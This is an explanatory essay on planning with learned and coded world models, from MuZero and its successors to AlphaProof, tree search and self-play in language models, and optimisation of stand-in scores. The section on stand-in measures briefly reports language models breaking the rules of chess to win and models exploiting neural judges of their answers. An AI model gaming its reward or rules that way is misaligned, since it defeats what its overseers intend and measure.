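MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. It scored below the human testers in six games, which the averages don't show. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, while the testers averaged 4,753. The player needs a long series of correct actions to earn any points in that game, so early play gives the networks almost no rewards to learn from.

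Schrittwieser and colleagues also let MuZero search for longer than it had in training. In Go, where training searches took about 0.1 seconds, MuZero kept getting stronger up to 10 seconds per move and matched AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. In Atari, where training searches used 50 simulations, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. The researchers think the learned model is less accurate in Atari. Search also helped less there because MuZero already played well with its policy alone.

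### Chance, scarce data and video compression

The original MuZero predicts a single next state for each move, which does not suit games with dice. Stochastic MuZero, described in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022), splits each step in two. One network predicts the *afterstate*, the situation after the player's move but before the dice roll. Another gives probabilities for the chance outcomes, and the search samples from them.

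Stochastic MuZero is not told the possible outcomes of chance events. It learned to distinguish 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of different rolls of two dice, and only one in Go, which has no chance events. It played Go as well as the original MuZero. In backgammon it beat the Grandmaster setting of the program GNUbg while searching far fewer positions than the several million GNUbg searches per move. It also outperformed the best earlier programs at the number puzzle 2048, although those had an exact simulator of the game.

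Real tasks often provide far less experience than 200 million frames. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents EfficientZero, which learned each Atari game from two hours of play. Its mean score was 194% of the human level and its median 109%, so it beat the human testers in roughly half the games. DQN, DeepMind's early Atari program, had reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 500 times as much data.

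EfficientZero makes three changes to MuZero. First, it trains the predicted hidden state to match the encoding of what actually happened next, which provides hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step. Second, it predicts the total reward over several steps without predicting when each reward will come. In the tennis-like game Pong, for example, it is easy to predict that a motionless player will miss the ball, but hard to predict in which frame. Third, it uses its current model to re-estimate the value of positions from old games played by weaker versions of the program.

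MuZero has also had a practical use in video compression. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) used it to choose how strongly to compress each frame, on a scale from 0 to 255, aiming for the best picture quality within a size limit. Using too much data on a quiet opening leaves too little for fast action later, so choosing well requires planning.

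This task has no opponent, so the researchers made MuZero compete with its own earlier results. For each video and size limit, the program keeps a running average of these results. When both the new attempt and the average stay within the limit, the new attempt wins if its quality is better. Otherwise, it wins if it exceeds the limit by less. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

On 3,062 five-second video clips, MuZero's files were on average 6.28% smaller than the standard method's at the same quality. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average reduction of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. The task suits MuZero unusually well, because software can measure size and quality exactly and the program can practise on as many videos as it needs.

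### Errors accumulate with depth

A learned model bases each prediction on the one before, so errors accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the probability that all 50 steps of a plan are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps right | 20 steps right | 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 60% |
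| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

This calculation can be too pessimistic, because a plan may survive a wrong detail and MuZero makes only one move before it observes the real result and searches again. It can also be too optimistic, because a wrong prediction may give the network a state unlike any in its training, which makes further errors more likely. A chess engine with the exact rules avoids this problem because it computes every position in a line correctly, even if it misjudges the one it reaches after 40 plies.

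### Search favours the model's mistakes

The errors also do more harm than random ones would, because a search looks for the plan with the best predicted result. In the earlier example of ten moves all worth 0, with errors of 0.1 in their scores, the best-looking move was overrated by about 0.15. With a thousand options the figure is 0.32, and with a million, 0.49. When the model is learned, the search may pick a plan because the model wrongly predicts that it will work. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that the robot can push a block through the corner of a wall, a thorough search for the shortest route is likely to find that shortcut.

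In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) tested whether extra planning can make a robot less likely to succeed. In the simulated task, a robot pushes a block until the scene matches a goal image. The planner starts with a series of movements and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the predicted distance from the goal. Chen replayed the same first ten commands, then allowed 4, 8 or 12 adjustments at the next decision and 8 at every later one. The robot succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively.

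Both lost successes came from the same scene, under two different models. With one model, 8 adjustments cut the predicted distance to the goal from 19.7 to 10.3, but the robot failed where it had succeeded with 4. With the other, 12 adjustments cut it from 21.7 to 7.5, with the same result. One scene is very little evidence of how often this happens, and Chen did not establish the cause. The model may have been inaccurate, the distance measure may have been at fault, or both.

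A better planner can sometimes avoid a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) therefore counts a failure as *search error* if another planner could have avoided it with the same model and computing budget. If one planner fails 40% of the time and another 15%, search error accounts for at least 25 percentage points of the first planner's failure rate.

Even a perfect model does not guarantee a good plan. *IMWM* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced a model's predictions with the true behaviour of the environment. The planner barely improved, and it did worse on one task. The planner used the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which repeatedly samples many plans, keeps the best, and samples new plans similar to those.

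Probably the strongest result of 2026 on planning with learned models came from training the planner too. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained one network to evaluate predicted outcomes and another to improve a plan step by step. Their system, RP1, matched or beat existing planners at visual navigation, reaching with a robot arm and handling objects. It had near-perfect success in several settings and used a thousandth as many simulated plans as CEM, the strongest alternative. It also planned up to 67 times faster. But RP1 learns from the predictions of an already trained model, so its training improves the planner and doesn't correct the model.

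### Rules written by a language model

When someone can describe the rules in words, a language model can turn them into a program that ordinary search can use. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*.

1. Give Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules and the records of five games.
2. Ask it for Python code that lists the legal moves, updates the position after a move, and reports the score and the end of the game.
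3. Check the code against every move in the five records. Send any errors back to the model for correction, until the code passes or the model has had 500 attempts.
4. Run MCTS on the code, with 1,000 simulations per move.

For games with hidden information, the model also writes a function that generates possible hidden cards or moves that fit what the player has seen. The search then combines its results within each information set, the group of game states the player cannot tell apart.

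The researchers played this system against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, and against the same kind of search using the true rules. A player forfeited if it made an illegal move, and a program also forfeited if it crashed. The table combines the results of 100 games in each seat. The researchers invented the games marked "new", so Gemini could not have seen them in training.

| Game | Wins, draws and losses against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Wins, draws and losses against search with the true rules |
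|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200, 0, 0 | 200 | 15, 0, 185 |
| Connect Four | 200, 0, 0 | 3 | 97, 0, 103 |
| Noughts and crosses | 5, 195, 0 | 0 | 0, 200, 0 |
| Generalised noughts and crosses (new) | 182, 1, 17 | 0 | 125, 0, 75 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 200, 0, 0 | 189 | 67, 73, 60 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 166, 8, 26 | 16 | 17, 173, 10 |
| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 68, 14, 118 | 16 | 51, 16, 133 |

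The other three games have hidden information and are scored in points. The system averaged 8.9 points to Gemini's 4.0 in a bargaining game and scored slightly higher in Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, though those results varied a lot. It also won at gin rummy, but only because Gemini forfeited nearly every game. The code for gin rummy still failed many of its tests after 500 attempts, and the system forfeited 94% of games against an opponent that searched with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's complicated scoring.

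They conclude that the system matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of War. The forfeits make this weaker evidence about strategy. In backgammon and generalised chess, the results mostly show that code follows the rules more reliably than Gemini did. Connect Four and generalised noughts and crosses are better evidence for search, because Gemini lost nearly all those games while playing legal moves.

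The paper describes the two programs as similarly good in every perfect-information game, but its table shows the system losing 185 of 200 backgammon games to the program with the true rules. The system's code had predicted 99.93% of test moves correctly, so high accuracy on the test did not ensure equal play.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the basic experiment on two games. In Connect Four, search using the generated code beat the same language model 29–1. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total.

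Correct code is as exact at its fiftieth step as at its first, whereas a learned network gradually loses accuracy. People can also read the code and fix it. But a wrong rule gives the wrong result every time it applies, and the search may choose plans that depend on it. The tests can miss the error if the rule never comes up in the example games. Five games of random moves might easily contain no castling, for instance.

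Checking the code during play can catch some of these errors. *OPINE-World* (2026) does this in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The system writes a program that models the game from what it has observed, then uses the program to search for a series of actions that earns a reward. If the game doesn't respond as predicted, the system stops following the plan, collects similar examples and repairs the code. When it can't find a plan that earns a reward, it can try actions whose effects it has rarely seen or that have given conflicting results.

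## Using search and self-play outside games

AlphaZero's method suits chess because the rules are exact, the program can restart the game at will and see the whole position, the set of moves is limited, the result is undisputed, and self-play provides an opponent of equal strength.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, wrote a commentary on AlphaZero for *Science* in 2018. According to Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*, he considered board games a logical place for AI to start because players can see all the information they need. Fortune (2018) quotes him urging researchers to move on to "a new generation of games".

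In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league in the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at another video game, Dota 2. Both games hide much of the map and allow a vast number of actions, and neither program used tree search. But like chess and shogi, both games have exact rules and an undisputed winner, and the programs could restart them freely.

Work outside games usually lacks more of the six. The table gives a rough verdict on four kinds of work.

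| | Theorem proving | Coding | Laboratory science | Running a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes, in a formal language | Mostly | Only partly known | No |
| Free restarts | Yes | Usually | No, experiments take time and materials | No |
| Full view | Yes | Of the code, but not of what users want | No | No |
| Limited set of moves | No | No | No | No |
| Undisputed result | Yes, for the statement as written | Only as far as the tests go | Sometimes, after repeated measurements | Profit, but it comes late and depends partly on luck |
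| Equal opponent | No | No | No | Competitors, but of any strength |

AlphaZero's first successors outside games worked on problems like those in the first column, where a program can restart freely and check its result exactly.

### Faster algorithms

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) turned the search for faster matrix multiplication into a single-player game. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, plus some extra additions. The saving grows for large matrices, because a program can divide them into blocks and apply the method repeatedly.

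AlphaTensor represents matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional grid that records which products contribute to which entries of the answer. Each move subtracts a simple pattern that corresponds to one multiplication. The game ends when only zeros are left, so every finished game is a correct algorithm, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications it uses.

For 4×4 matrices, a move consists of 48 integers, each from −2 to 2, which allows 5⁴⁸, or about 3.6 × 10³³, combinations. AlphaTensor kept AlphaZero's tree search but considered only a sample of moves suggested by its policy. It also trained on problems that the researchers made by adding up random patterns, so each problem came with a known solution.

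AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, while applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a method that works for complex numbers and takes 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve used a language model to write and repeatedly revise programs, without AlphaZero-style tree search.

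AlphaDev (2023) used AlphaZero's method to build sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, with rewards for correct output and speed. For three numbers, it found a routine of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Routines for very short lists can be tested on every possible order, because five different numbers have only 120. The developers of a widely used C++ library adopted the routines, which made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

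Both systems worked without an opponent, and AlphaTensor had far more moves to choose from than any board game allows. But both still had exact rules and could restart at will, and a program could score every attempt.

### A proof checker as referee

In 2018 Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaZero's engineers, told Scientific American that the algorithm might one day help a mathematician "through a sequence of steps to arrive at a proof". AlphaProof did this in 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced the result, and a *Nature* paper described the method in November 2025.

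AlphaProof treats proving a statement as a game. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. A position is a list of known facts and a *goal*, the statement still to be proved. A move is a *tactic*, an instruction that changes the goal or proves it.

Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The known facts are that *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, and the program must find a whole number whose double is *a* + *b*. If it proposes *m* + *n*, the new goal is *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*), which simple algebra proves. Proposing *m* × *n* is like making a legal chess move that loses, because Lean accepts the step, but the new goal is false for most numbers and the program cannot prove it.

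AlphaProof's training works as follows.

1. Give the network a goal. It suggests several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need.
2. Choose a tactic with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero's, and let Lean apply it. Lean rejects any tactic that breaks its rules.
3. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, prove them all. The search values the split by its hardest part.
4. When no goals remain, have the kernel check the whole proof.
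5. Train the network on the proofs that pass, then return to step 1 with another problem.

In step 3, the program again faces something like an opponent. It needs only one good tactic but must prove every part that the tactic leaves, just as a chess player must be ready for every reply.

Lean's kernel checks proofs, much as the rules of chess determine who won, but it provides less information to learn from. Every chess game produces a result, whereas a failed proof search does not show whether the statement is false or merely hard. AlphaProof therefore tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and it needs many problems that it can only just solve. To supply problems, a language model translated about a million of them from ordinary mathematical writing into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation can still be a useful exercise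 because Lean can check a proof of the resulting statement.

For hard contest problems, the researchers also trained AlphaProof on variants of each problem. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of them, and AlphaProof practised on these while it worked on the original. In an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2024) relays examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli: AlphaProof might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. The variants partly replace an equal opponent by providing problems close to the program's current level.

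In the *Nature* paper, a long tree search solved about 44% of a set of past olympiad problems, and training on variants raised that share to about 58%. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the share rose from about 39% to 56%. The variant training also used far more computation per problem, so these results do not compare the two methods with equal computation.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point below the gold-medal threshold. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours.

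### Checking 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's language model, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The result is evidence of how far exact checking can extend, but it isn't evidence for AlphaZero's method, because the published accounts of the checks do not say whether game-style tree search was used.

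The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements: the formal statement must express the right conjecture, the code must compile, the code must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

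In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes a separate check on university computers. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on.

Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was a 265-page working draft that reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements it did not yet prove. A journal referee would normally have to follow the argument before accepting it, but the Lean checks do not require anyone to follow it. A learning program can use the same kind of check to score proofs that no person has read.

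Only the first of the four requirements needs human judgement, and people can get it wrong. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that found a short disproof of a faulty Lean statement of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2003. The statement came from a public collection and had left out a condition. This kind of error was less likely with the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of it.

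### Tree search in language models

A language model can also reason in ordinary text, where no kernel checks each step. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search on this kind of reasoning and listed it among the unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. The researchers divided answers into steps, searched for good answers with a value model as a guide, and trained on the results, much as AlphaZero does.

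The researchers gave two reasons for the failure. One was the number of possible continuations. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, so there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, compared with 10⁵⁰⁵ paths in Go's game tree. Most of these texts are nonsense, but the researchers still had to limit the branches at each step, and the search could then get stuck on mediocre answers.

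The other reason was that DeepSeek could not train a good enough value model. A half-finished argument is hard to judge because the model may later correct a mistake in it, or it may look sound and lead nowhere. The value model guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the system then learns from. DeepSeek concluded that tree search could improve answers if it started with a good value model, but that getting a model to improve itself repeatedly through search remained difficult.

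A simpler method worked better. The model wrote several complete answers to each problem, a program compared each final answer with the correct one, and training made the better answers more likely. The score of R1-Zero, the version trained only in this way, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 American mathematics contest. As in chess and shogi, the model could start over freely and each result was beyond dispute, but the training did not use tree search.

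Microsoft researchers reported success with tree search in the same month, so DeepSeek's failure does not rule the method out. Their system, rStar-Math, addressed DeepSeek's problems in two ways. It wrote every step with a piece of Python code and discarded steps whose code did not run. Its value model also learned only which of two steps was better, which is easier than giving each an exact value. After four rounds of search and training, a model with 7 billion weights solved 90.0% of a standard set of contest problems with search, up from 58.8% for the original model on its own. But rStar-Math trained on problems with known final answers, which the search used to determine which lines had succeeded.

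Tree search has also contributed to research mathematics. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, uses MCTS and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports on the first of Paul Erdős's open problems recognised as solved by AI alone, with no earlier solution in the literature. Aristotle produced the Lean proof, but it started from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro, so the result is only partly due to tree search.

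### A loop instead of a tree

DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus (2026) combines AlphaProof with a general language model. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the system keeps a collection of unfinished proofs. Agents running the language model pick one, revise it and test it in Lean, and they can use AlphaProof's tree search to prove a missing part.

AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open Erdős problems. But *Eureka* (2026) points out that a much simpler system also solved them, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. In that system, a language model wrote a proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again.

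Moalla and colleagues tested how far such a loop can go. In their system, a model edits a proof and searches Mathlib, and Lean reports errors after every edit. When an attempt fails, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. No one tells it how to divide the problem or which line to explore next. Some successful attempts used more than a thousand summaries, and some took up to 95 hours.

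| Problems | Specialised system | Simple loop |
|---|---|---|
| 672 Putnam problems, same language model | 597 solved, $1.47 per problem | 598 solved, $1.08 per problem |
| 100 research conjectures with known solutions | 50 solved, by AlphaProof | 78 solved, with GPT-5.6 Sol |

The first row is the fairer comparison because both systems used the same model. In the second row, GPT-5.6 Sol is much newer than AlphaProof and may have been trained on some of the solutions. On five open Erdős problems, the loop also gave better results for the money than the full AlphaProof Nexus with the same language model. None of these had a published solution, but five problems are a small sample.

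Moalla and colleagues see this as another case of Sutton's bitter lesson about general methods. The loop is still a kind of search, since it proposes, tests and revises. But the language model's output determines what to try next, whereas AlphaZero uses a fixed selection rule.

Weaker models may still benefit from tree search. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tested whether models could write programs and prove them correct. In a plain loop without tree search, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% of 423 tasks, which left little room for improvement. Smaller models did worse, and the paper proposes tree search as a way to keep them from getting stuck on one approach.

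### Self-play in language models

AlphaZero could generate as many training games as it needed by playing itself, whereas R1-Zero needed problems with known answers. In *Absolute Zero* (May 2025), Zhao and colleagues had a language model write its own problems. The model proposes a short Python program and an input, and running the program gives the correct output. The model then must work out the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples.

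The reward for proposing a problem is 0 if the model always solves it or always fails. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the model's success rate, so a problem solved in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. This favours problems that are hard but possible to solve, much as an equal opponent in chess is hard but possible to beat. A model with 7 billion weights gained about 10 percentage points on average across tests of coding and mathematics. It did not practise on human-written problems, though it had already learned from a great deal of human-written text and code.

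*SPIRAL* (2025) trained a small language model from the Qwen family by having it play copies of itself at noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has three cards. Training on Kuhn poker alone improved its results by 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. The researchers argue that habits such as working through cases carry over from the game.

In another 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues found that a different Qwen model gained about 21 percentage points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Training can evidently bring out skills that such a model already has, even when the rewards are uninformative, so *SPIRAL*'s gains may come only partly from the game.

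Both methods need something outside the model to judge the result. *Absolute Zero* uses Python to check whether an answer is right, and *SPIRAL* uses the game's rules to determine who wins.

### When the score is a stand-in

Most work has no referee of this kind, so a learning program has to use a *stand-in measure*, something it can score that usually correlates with what people want. Passing software tests stands in for a program that works, and good ratings stand in for a helpful answer. Optimising such a measure can improve the results at first and then make them worse.

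Suppose a program generates plans and picks the one with the highest score. For most plans, the score is the true quality plus an error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one plan in a thousand exploits a flaw in the measure and scores higher than any plan that doesn't, although its true quality is only 0.

| Plans generated | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Average true quality of the chosen plan |
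|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.00 |

Without the flaw, the average would have kept rising, reaching 2.72 for 10,000 plans. Because of the flaw, the program does best with a moderate search, and a large search is no better than choosing at random. The score keeps rising even as the results get worse, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

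Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found this pattern in language models in 2022. They let a large network that scores answers play the part of human judgement and trained smaller networks to imitate it. They then chose answers that a smaller network scored highly. The large network's score rose at first and then fell. When the program picked the best of several answers, the large network's score followed the formula

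score = *d* (α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The score is highest when *d* is α/2β, and beyond that point, stronger optimisation makes the answers worse. Larger imitation networks generally allowed more optimisation before the decline.

A chess engine's evaluation function is a stand-in too, for the result of the game. Every game ends with a result that the evaluation cannot change, so training corrects many of the evaluation's errors, though KataGo's defeats show that some survive. A company that rewards its software for customer ratings may go years without such a correction.

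When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it scored answers with fixed rules because it had found that a model in large-scale training can learn to exploit a neural network that judges its answers. Fixed rules help only if they cover everything that matters. In a 2025 study by Palisade Research, some language models told to win at chess broke the intended rules instead of outplaying their opponent.

### Can experience provide the score?

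Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton are optimistic about tasks without an exact score. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that models trained on human writing are approaching the limits of what they can learn from it, and that the next models will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more.

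In place of a game's referee, they propose using the many measurements available in the world, such as exam results, profits, energy use and heart rates. An agent that helps someone get fitter could learn from that person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user's feedback would determine how much each measurement counts, so a little human judgement could guide a lot of automatic learning. If people became unhappy with the results, the system could adjust the reward before much harm was done.

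Silver and Sutton's strongest point is that an agent cannot learn anything human experts fail to appreciate if those experts score its plans before anyone carries them out. A plan's results can show that the experts were wrong, just as self-play let AlphaZero go beyond human ideas about chess.

Some evidence suggests that progress on checkable tasks also speeds up less checkable work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied research at Anthropic in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work on research and development probably caused most of the increase. Choosing research directions is an open-ended task, so this finding supports the optimists. But the estimate relies at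 least partly on an index of benchmark scores, so it does not directly measure progress on work that benchmarks miss.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results, where training by trial and error works best. When they gave leading agents open-ended research tasks, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

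METR's own tests show the same pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, they continued to improve exponentially on coding tasks.

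Figures from inside the AI companies also suggest a gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80% success. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies and the benchmarks measure tasks differently, so the exact ratios mean little, but the differences in method would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

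These results describe current models, and later ones may do better. Narayanan accepts that agents could overcome their limits in creativity and judgement in the near future. He puts more weight on a problem that also affects human researchers. People end up optimising for productivity, which is easy to see, because real scientific progress "only becomes clear in retrospect".

The two positions conflict most directly over goals whose results take years to arrive. Silver and Sutton can reply that an agent should learn from early signals, which people can correct when they prove misleading. That works well for fitness, where a bad plan shows within weeks. But if a research direction takes five years to prove its worth, a thousand projects run in parallel would give only a thousand results after five years, while AlphaZero finished 44 million games of chess in nine hours.
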